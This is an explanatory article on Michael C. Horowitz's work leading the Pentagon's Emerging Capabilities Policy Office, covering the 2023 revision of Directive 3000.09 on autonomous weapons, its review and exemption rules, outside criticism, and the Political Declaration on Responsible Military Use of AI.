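# Michael C. Horowitz and the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

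## Why the Pentagon created the office and what Horowitz was appointed to do, 2021–2022

In April 2022, the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz temporarily left the University of Pennsylvania to become the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the U.S. Department of Defense. The new office was responsible for policy on artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and other new military technology. In July 2023 the Pentagon merged it into a larger office, and Horowitz became the first Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities. He held that title until his last day, 8 August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*.

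The Pentagon uses "emerging capabilities" to mean technologies that the armed forces are developing but have not yet brought into regular use. The office's list included AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons (very fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight), directed energy (lasers and high-powered microwaves) and biotechnology.

### A policy staff among researchers and buyers

The office was part of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (OSD Policy), the civilian staff that advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy and policy. OSD Policy is one of six under secretaries' offices that report directly to the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Congress created the under secretary's post in 1978 and first gave it specific duties in 1986, partly to strengthen civilian authority over the military.

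OSD Policy does not develop or buy weapons, but it influences how other parts of the department spend a great deal of money. Its staff write the National Defense Strategy, which sets the department's priorities, and the annual Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets out what the armed services should plan and budget for. They also review war plans and deal with allied governments. The under secretary who leads OSD Policy is the principal adviser for the planning phase of the budget process, according to the position's charter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (USD(P))* (2020).

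Two other under secretaries are responsible for research and purchasing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, divides duties for the same weapons among them and the under secretary for policy. The research under secretary oversees the standards for testing these weapons and sets research priorities. The acquisition under secretary oversees the purchasing rules and has a say before a weapon goes into service. The policy under secretary oversees how the department develops and uses autonomy in weapons, and approves its position on selling such weapons abroad.

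Much of the new office's work depended on what counts as an autonomous weapon system. Directive 3000.09 defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The test is who picks the target, so a weapon that needs no further input to attack is autonomous even if a supervisor can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has already selected. It may track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself in, and many homing missiles fall into this class.

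The operator's selection also has to be fairly specific. A particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model would be autonomous. The definition applies whether or not a weapon uses AI.

The core wording dates from the directive's first version, issued in November 2012 and still in force when Horowitz arrived. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The argument over the term "autonomous weapons" has continued through several changes of officials. In July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what it means.

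### A scholar of how militaries absorb new weapons

Horowitz already had a theory about the problem the office was meant to solve when he took the job. He had earned a doctorate in government at Harvard and become Richard Perry Professor at Penn. From February 2020 he also directed Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs. He had been a fellow in OSD Policy at the Pentagon in 2013. According to *Michael C. Horowitz*, his official U.S. Department of Defense biography, his earlier Pentagon work was on force development, or deciding what kind of military the strategy requires and what it should be able to do. Omnia, a Penn magazine, reports that he was a senior fellow for defence technology at the Council on Foreign Relations when the Pentagon chose him.

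The theory comes from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which Horowitz set out to explain why some new ways of fighting spread between militaries while others hardly spread. His answer was "adoption capacity". To adopt an innovation, a military needs the money to buy or build the hardware and the organisational ability to change its recruiting, training and operations enough to use the innovation properly.

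He tested the idea on cases that differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so a state's ability to acquire them depends heavily on money, though many states that could afford them chose to rely on an American alliance instead. The obstacle to suicide bombing was organisational. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were set in their ways and had succeeded with older methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on matching the American fleet and invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles.

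Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that AI is an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, so its military effects are hard to forecast. If commercial firms keep leading the research and military uses stay close to civilian ones, many countries will be able to adopt AI and none will hold a lead for long. If the important military uses need defence-only research, or computing power that only the richest can pay for, early adopters will gain much more.

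Horowitz warned the United States that leading militaries often struggle to adapt to new technology, because it is hard to make the bureaucratic case for change inside an organisation that believes it is already ahead. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best battleship navy in the world and at first saw the carrier's planes as spotters for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval war.

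In January 2024 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked Horowitz to assess the Pentagon using his own theory. Horowitz replied that its adoption capacity for AI and autonomy was "improving, but we have more work to do", according to CSIS's transcript, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He cited growing investment in research, testing and experiments and, on the organisational side, new or promoted institutions. These included the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), created in 2022 to speed the department's practical use of data tools and AI, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology and by then reported directly to the Secretary. He also said that many military uses of AI are back-office work, such as gathering files for Army promotion boards.

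*DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment* (Clark, 2024), the department's news service report on the remarks, said that the department was "making leaps" in fielding new technology. Horowitz's evidence does not quite support that. He was an official describing his own administration's record, and most of what he listed was spending and reorganisation, which are inputs. According to his own 2018 article, adoption is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a service sees as its central task, or lowers the standing of the people who run the service, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A new office at headquarters can help with these problems but cannot resolve them.

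### Kahl's office and its four jobs

Colin Kahl, Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from April 2021 to July 2023 according to Brookings, launched the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in late 2021. Mara Karlin, who became Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans and Capabilities in August 2021, oversaw the office's formation, according to her official biography, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Mara E. Karlin*. Mitovich (2022), in *Perry World House director takes leave of absence*, reported that Penn's leaders told the faculty of Horowitz's departure on 22 March 2022 and that his leave began on 6 April. The university's announcement, by Perry World House (2022), called the office "newly-created". When he returned two years later, Perry World House (2024) wrote that he had gone to Washington "to create" it, which slightly overstates his role, since Horowitz told the CSIS audience that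 Kahl created it. Horowitz's job was to build up the office and run it.

Horowitz reported to Karlin, whose part of OSD Policy produced the National Defense Strategy and the guidance on developing the force. This was a sensible place for a technology office that hoped to influence those documents, because it was close to the people writing them.

No founding memo, staff count or budget for the office is public. The fullest account of its purpose from the time is *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies* (Garamone, 2022), an article based on an interview with Horowitz that the department's own news service published on 27 May 2022. According to the article, the office was created because the Pentagon had focused on speeding up the development of technology and its delivery to troops, while the policy work sometimes lagged. Kahl wanted to address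 that problem early. Horowitz hoped to prevent one part of the Pentagon from developing the technology while another, out of touch with it, wrote the strategy.

The first job was to get new technology into the department's strategy, planning guidance and budget reviews in ways that would speed adoption. This job had the most leverage, because technology left out of the guidance must be funded another way. It was also the job where Horowitz depended most on others, because a separate Force Development Office led OSD Policy's work on the planning guidance and the budget until the merger of July 2023.

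The second concerned weapons that call for extra scrutiny. Horowitz told Garamone that the department had decided some types needed review beyond its many ordinary checks, and that his office would manage policy on some of those reviews and advise the under secretary. The main example was Directive 3000.09, which requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Kahl and his peers made those decisions under rules that Horowitz's staff maintained.

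The third was strategic stability, meaning how well rival powers, above all nuclear-armed ones, can get through a crisis without either side feeling pushed to strike first. Horowitz's staff were to work out how autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons would affect it. He added that the danger often comes from combining a new technology with an old weapon, which together upset a balance that neither would upset alone.

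The last part of the job was to work with allies and partners, both on new capabilities and on what Inside Defense reported as "emerging technology diplomacy", meaning talks with other governments about how countries develop and use these technologies.

Horowitz's appearance before a House subcommittee in March 2023 gives an idea of what this meant in practice. The Army, Navy, Air Force and several defence agencies described their hypersonic programmes, and Horowitz (2023) explained what the programmes were for in his prepared statement, *Hypersonic Weapons in the Context of the National Defense Strategy*. He said that hypersonic missiles would complement the existing arsenal and could play a critical role in some missions, and that it was "not enough to simply spend and produce more" without new ideas about how to fight with them. He named no programme that the strategy argued against, though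 a prepared statement to Congress would be unlikely to do so.

The closest thing to a written mandate is Aiyer's *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a set of official slides from 2024 that covers the merged office. It lists policy and strategy for emerging capabilities "including integration into planning and budgets", along with technology diplomacy. The office's missions include ethical policies for using new technology and ways to lower the risk of accidental conflict and arms races. All of this matches what Horowitz told Garamone two years earlier, which suggests that the original assignment changed little in the merger.

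### Who does what on AI

The office was meant to speed up the adoption of AI, so its work overlapped with that of CDAO, which the Pentagon was setting up at about the same time. In 2024, Allen asked Horowitz how the two divided the work. Horowitz said CDAO was in charge of "actually doing AI" across the department, which meant spreading tools, connecting what the separate services were building, and finding efficiencies. He said OSD Policy took the lead on what the department wanted AI for, how that fitted the National Defense Strategy, and how it related to the rest of the U.S. government's work. If the Army wanted software to sort drone footage, for example, CDAO would work on getting good software into use quickly, while Policy would consider whether to fund that kind of software ahead of something else, given a strategy centred on China.

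The two offices' roles overlap. Horowitz conceded that in many cases they worked "left seat, right seat", like a pilot and co-pilot. Both were responsible for speed of adoption. CDAO also makes policy. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, it sets the rules for showing that AI-enabled systems meet the department's ethical principles and issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. Separating purpose from execution works well enough in a budget document, but it is harder when deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to use, because the answer depends on both the engineering and the mission.

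### "Responsible speed"

After he left, Horowitz (2024) said in *Perry World House Q&A* that the office had two aims: faster adoption of technologies such as AI, and "good governance and norms of responsible behavior" around them. He had summed up both aims in May 2022, a month into the job, when he told a symposium that the United States needed to act with "responsible speed".

He used "responsible" to mean doing enough safety work and testing, particularly for AI, and thinking through the ethical and strategic questions before a weapon arrives. Inside Defense quoted him calling the safety work and testing "really important". Breaking Defense's *'Responsible speed'* reported his view that this work reflected American values and would make the country stronger. He added, "We just can't let that stop us from being faster." He also told Garamone that the need to make such choices must not slow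 the department while its competitors were moving so fast.

Taken literally, this would require careful review that takes no time, which is impossible. The phrase also includes no rule for cases where proper testing would take a year longer than a rival is likely to wait. Horowitz gave his best answer in the 2024 conversation with Allen, where he argued that an unsafe or unpredictable weapon "doesn't work" and commanders won't trust it, so testing is part of getting it into use. This argument is persuasive about reliability but less persuasive about strategic stability, because a missile can perform exactly as designed and still make a crisis more dangerous by cutting the time the other side has to think.

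Other officials focused instead on incentives that spring. Mike Brown, then the outgoing director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon should reward programme managers for speed rather than for compliance and reducing risk. He accepted that more projects would fail, but thought the department could learn from the failures. Heidi Shyu, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a House subcommittee that once a programme has a fixed schedule and fixed costs, everyone plans conservatively because "if you fail… your career is dead".

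Brown and Horowitz were partly talking about different kinds of failure. Brown was concerned with commercial technology, where a bad purchase usually wastes money and causes some embarrassment, while the reviews in Horowitz's portfolio dealt with weapons that might attack the wrong target. A manager could follow Brown's advice when buying logistics software and Horowitz's when building an armed drone. But the two kinds of product already overlapped, because the advances in AI that made autonomous weapons more practical were coming largely from commercial firms. A manager rewarded for speed also has little reason to welcome two extra rounds of approval.

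They also disagreed about the Pentagon's commitment to new technology. Horowitz said he had never been more confident in it, and pointed to the creation of CDAO. The Pentagon had also requested $130.1 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 2023, its largest such request ever, as Breaking Defense noted. Brown, who was leaving, said he was frustrated that his unit lacked support and that the leadership had not agreed its work was a priority.

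## Rewriting the rules on autonomous weapons, January 2023

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on 25 January 2023, nine months after Horowitz arrived. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the new version, which Horowitz had played a major role in preparing. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen called him the official "with responsibility for shepherding the policy". Horowitz wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that his office had rewritten the directive.

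### The 2012 directive and its misreadings

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the rules in November 2012. It required every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The U.S. Department of Defense made only minor amendments to it before 2023.

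Most weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, then went through the ordinary approval process. Supervised autonomous weapons did too if they defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and did not select people as targets. The same was true of non-lethal weapons, such as some electronic jammers, that acted only against equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding: the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking military officer), the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics.

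The immediate reason for the revision was that the Pentagon has to update, reissue or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" drove the release, according to Breaking Defense. The directive was also out of date. It required a signature from the head of acquisition, technology and logistics, a post the department had split in two in 2018. The department had also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and nobody had settled how they applied to autonomous weapons.

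Horowitz put more weight on misunderstanding. He told the CSIS audience in January 2024 that outsiders thought the department was "maybe building killer robots in the basement", while some insiders believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. Allen had already found officers making a similar mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under Pentagon policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle". Pentagon policy contained no such rule, and the directive exempted the kind of defence he was working on from senior review. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force against people.

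The war in Ukraine made the mistake more serious. Both sides jam the radio links to each other's drones, and a remotely piloted drone that loses its link is useless unless it can continue on its own. An officer who wrongly believed that the rules forbade this capability would not ask for it.

### How a weapon gets approved

The 2023 directive, like the old one, leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Among the weapons it does cover, the U.S. Department of Defense exempts four classes from senior review:

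- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

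The U.S. Navy has used one such defensive weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a rapid-firing gun that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

If a programme's managers think their weapon is exempt, purchasing rules should require them to record the reason before formal development and again before fielding. If it is not exempt, the service developing it must ask the under secretary for policy for a senior review and, under paragraph 4.1 of the directive, mark the request for the attention of the "Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office". Horowitz held that post in January 2023, so every request in the department was supposed to go to his office.

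Research, prototypes and experiments need no senior review. The first review comes just before a weapon enters formal development, after its technology has matured and engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations rather than tests or exercises. At each stage, three officials must all approve, and they must verify seven things, which the table groups by subject.

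| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Equipment, training and doctrine demonstrably allow for it |
| Limits | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
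| Failure and tampering | The design keeps the risk low | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Realistic tests are complete; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist for following the AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
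| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Some of these checks, including the one on AI, rely on promises about later conduct, which programmes do not always keep. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon weapons and other projects using AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

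In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four approving officials can also ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review.

### The working group

The new directive also created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. The other members come from the offices of the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, the General Counsel, CDAO, the office that oversees operational testing, and the Joint Staff. A service can ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to find.

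The group advises but cannot approve or reject a weapon. Horowitz said its job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. This addressed a practical complaint about the 2012 directive. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, told Breaking Defense that under the old text it was unclear how to start a review or whom to talk to.

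In 2024 Horowitz told CSIS that getting so many senior officials to approve a weapon twice was "a huge bureaucratic lift". But in 2025, when he was trying to persuade the services not to fear the review process, he called the reviews "a simple checklist" of rules that already existed. Both descriptions can be true, since most of the checks are familiar and the hard part is getting the signatures, which will probably matter more to a programme manager choosing between two designs.

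### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A hypothetical munition that searches an area from the air for tanks of one model, and attacks any it finds, shows how the chart works. The first questions are whether the weapon falls under an earlier approval or is only semi-autonomous. This munition has no earlier approval, and it isn't semi-autonomous because a model of tank is too broad to count as a "specific target group", the directive's term for a group that an operator may select. The remaining questions concern defensive and non-lethal weapons, and the munition is neither, so it needs both approvals.

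If the operator instead picks out one formation of tanks, and the munition can attack only those, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. A manufacturer could not claim the exemption for a munition with both modes, because any autonomous mode triggers the senior review. Tan found a harder case, in which aircraft spot a formation and, 20 minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for the individual tanks, even though a person selected the formation.

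A gun on an uncrewed patrol boat, for example, might fire by itself at drones and missiles that approach the boat, while a remote operator watches and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It falls under the exemption for uncrewed vessels rather than the one for crewed ships, so it does not need the senior review, though it still needs ordinary testing and a legal review. If the Navy wanted it to fire at people, or to hunt ships that posed no threat to the boat, the exemption would no longer apply.

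The weak point in this exemption is the word "defending", which the directive does not define. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word was "doing a ton of work". He said a robot carrying supplies in enemy territory might run into tanks, and its gun could fight them in self-defence as long as it did not target humans, although tanks usually have people inside. An operator must still be able to stop the gun, and the law of war still applies, but neither rule requires a senior official to review the weapon beforehand.

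### What changed from 2012

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compared the two versions line by line for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He found that the essence of the review process was largely unchanged but that many details were new.

Several of the changes made the rules stricter. The 2012 text limited how long a weapon could go on attacking, and the new one also limits the area, so the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that can roam indefinitely. The officials who approve development must consider the risk to anyone or anything other than the target. A weapon also needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what officials approved before. Scharre thought this last addition was particularly important. It partly answers Allen's 2022 question of whether a weapon would need another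 review every time engineers retrained its machine-learning software. A small update would not require one, but the directive does not define how large a change must be to trigger a review.

Scharre considered the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on it.

Other changes loosened the rules. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also exempts networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere else. This suits a military that wants to spread its forces out. As Breaking Defense pointed out, it also means a weapon may keep firing after its remote supervisor has lost contact. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack,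 but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also new. Scharre noted that, unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles, it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

The standard of proof also became less strict. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. A new glossary entry defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The new wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee that a complicated weapon will never fail, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient.

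The 2023 directive made the waiver easier to request. The 2012 text used "and" in its list of officials who could ask for one, and the new text uses "or", so the officials no longer all need to agree. The new text also drops an exception that kept the old waiver from covering the legal review. That second change probably has little practical effect, because another paragraph of the new directive requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

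Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could skip senior review only if it was designed not to choose new targets after losing contact with its operator, for example because of jamming. The 2023 text drops this rule. The deletion makes little formal difference, because a drone that can choose new targets has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs senior review under either text.

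### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The new rules kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged. American diplomats had made it a central part of their position at the United Nations, and Scharre wrote that changing it would have been very significant.

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It never uses the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz wrote that this was intentional. He gave the example of a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own image-recognition software and cannot be called back. In his view, people have exercised judgment, just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, because they decided to use the weapon and remain accountable for it. He thought an autonomous tank would need closer supervision because it could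 meet a much wider variety of situations and targets.

The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" with no fixed level for every case. That flexibility lets one rule cover both the missile and the tank. It also gives officials little basis for rejecting a weapon, because some human judgment goes into launching almost anything. The limits on time and area, the tests and the signatures probably do more to restrain these weapons than the phrase does. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the requirement more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

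The confusion that had helped prompt Horowitz's rewrite persisted after it. In 2025 he conceded that senior leaders still sometimes cited a human-in-the-loop requirement that did not exist. The directive never states outright that there is no such requirement, which probably contributed to the confusion.

### Criticism from outside

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers. It objected mainly that the directive bans nothing. A weapon that selects and attacks people on its own is allowed if senior officials approve it, and that requirement can be waived. The group wanted a ban on weapons that target people and on any that operate without "meaningful human control". It welcomed the new limit on geographic area.

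Horowitz answered that the law of war already applies, and that a weapon that cannot comply would fail the legal review, whether or not it is autonomous. He also argued that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. His answer addresses the worry that autonomous weapons will break the law, but not the moral objection that a machine should not choose which people to kill, even lawfully. Testing would not settle that disagreement.

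The group also objected that the new text drops several uses of the word "control". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners on 30 January 2023 that this was "for technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only attacks on the wrong target and not other unintended harm. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The group's case is weaker here, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

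Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the directive was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see what they had to do to get a weapon approved. Horowitz described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He later wrote that fear of bureaucracy was holding back useful weapons, so he and Klare largely agreed about the directive's effect but disagreed about whether it was good. A clear procedure also makes it less likely that a weapon will go unreviewed by accident. According to Scharre, nothing in the purchasing process before 2023 prompted managers to check whether their weapon needed a review.

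### Has any weapon been through the review?

The procedure is hard to judge without knowing whether anyone has used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon approved.

After the update, officials stopped answering questions about reviews of autonomous weapons. At the January 2023 briefing, an unnamed official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that Horowitz said the same that summer. In August, a senior Pentagon expert went a little further, telling the outlet, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. A spokesperson again declined to comment in September.

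The Pentagon gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for its silence. Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to defend because an enemy could use the details, but it is harder to see what an enemy would learn from the number of reviews. The department gave that number in 2019, when it was zero. The silence is also hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which presented the new directive as proof of the department's commitment to being "a transparent global leader".

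The public record had barely changed by 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, after the White House ordered another update of the directive, Tan found no reports that the military was deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no official denial. Neither named a weapon that had passed the senior review.

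Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must also notify Congress of any waiver. Members of Congress may therefore know about approvals that have not been made public.

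## The declaration on military AI and the enlarged office, 2023–2024

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration offered other countries a looser version of the directive's rules. Horowitz, still director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, had worked on it with other officials. That July the Pentagon put him in charge of a larger office, which also drafted the Defense Planning Guidance.

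### Ten measures for military AI

The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Its term "military AI capabilities" includes software for payroll, promotions and sorting intelligence, according to Steene and Jenks's commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Shawn Steene advised OSD Policy on autonomous weapons and had helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary is close to an official reading.

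The November 2023 text contains ten measures, several of which describe good engineering and management. A military should give each AI system explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and keep records that its own staff can audit. It should also train the people who use the system or approve its use to understand its limits, partly to prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends.

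The declaration also says that states should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use AI lawfully, and should try to minimise unintended bias. They should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, and keep discussing the subject with one another.

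Much of the Declaration comes from Pentagon policy. Its measure on bias follows one of the department's AI ethical principles almost word for word, and Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight that states should provide. But the Declaration is far less demanding than the directive, because it lets each state decide which officials review what.

None of the ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. Horowitz told the CSIS audience that the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review already required human involvement in any decision to use them, that Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar public commitment in 2022, and that other nuclear powers were welcome to do the same. China objected to similar wording at a later military AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military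 Domain (REAIM)*. Omitting nuclear weapons may have made the Declaration easier to endorse, but China still did not endorse it.

The State and Defense Departments shared the work. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the Declaration in The Hague, and the State Department announced the endorsements and hosted the endorsing states' first meeting. Horowitz's office led for the Pentagon, according to Aiyer. In a profile for *The Penn Gazette*, Krueger (2025) called Horowitz the Declaration's author, which gives him too much credit. Steene and Jenks credited civilian and military officials in both departments, along with allies, and Horowitz called the Declaration a collaboration across the government.

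### The article that helped inspire it

In August 2024 Horowitz said one inspiration for the Declaration was an article he wrote with "a Perry World House research fellow and Penn alum", after a workshop there. He didn't give the article's title. The co-author was almost certainly Lauren Kahn, who graduated from Penn in 2019 and became a research fellow at Perry World House.

The most likely candidate is *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, which Horowitz and Kahn published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2021. Their October 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly* fits his description nearly as well. An earlier article in *Orbis* fits less well because it has a third author. All three discuss the same idea, so the only uncertainty is which article he meant.

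Confidence-building measures are arrangements in which states share information and make their military behaviour easier to interpret, so that one side is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. They date from the Cold War. Horowitz and Kahn cite the example of the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea, which did not require either side to give up any ships.

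The case for similar measures for AI rests on uncertainty. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that until states have seen a new technology in combat, they can't be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. Talking to one another could help them learn this sooner, before a misunderstanding occurs. Horowitz and his coauthors also warned that the Cold War measures would probably fail unless governments adapted them to current conditions.

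The Declaration kept the 1972 agreement's idea of openness and regular talks. That agreement was between the two main rivals of the day, but neither of America's main rivals endorsed the Declaration.

### Who endorsed it, and what that was worth

At first the Declaration was only an American statement. In April 2023 the Center for a New American Security warned that it could "die on the vine" without significant effort from Washington (CNAS, 2023). In June Horowitz said the government was working to bring other countries on board (Clark, *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*).

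Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). In January 2024, Horowitz put it at 51, including the United States. The latest count, as of 27 November 2024, is 58, which Krueger took from the State Department's website.

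The list includes close allies such as Britain and Japan, but also Ukraine, Singapore, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on it. Breaking Defense reported that India had not joined by March 2024 either.

That month the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states, at the University of Maryland. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then, so at least six of the countries attending had not. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. American officials wanted the states to meet in a different country each year, with workshops and wargames in between.

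The Declaration process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn had suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the separate series of summits that began in The Hague could take over some of the training and advice the Declaration's members used to provide.

The main objection to the Declaration is that it adds nothing to a state's legal obligations, so a government can endorse it and then ignore it without breaking any law. It also gives outsiders no right to inspect anything, because the measure on auditing applies only to a state's own defence staff. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what that means. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) was more hopeful. It acknowledged that the Declaration was neither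 a treaty nor a detailed framework, but called it a blueprint for a growing consensus.

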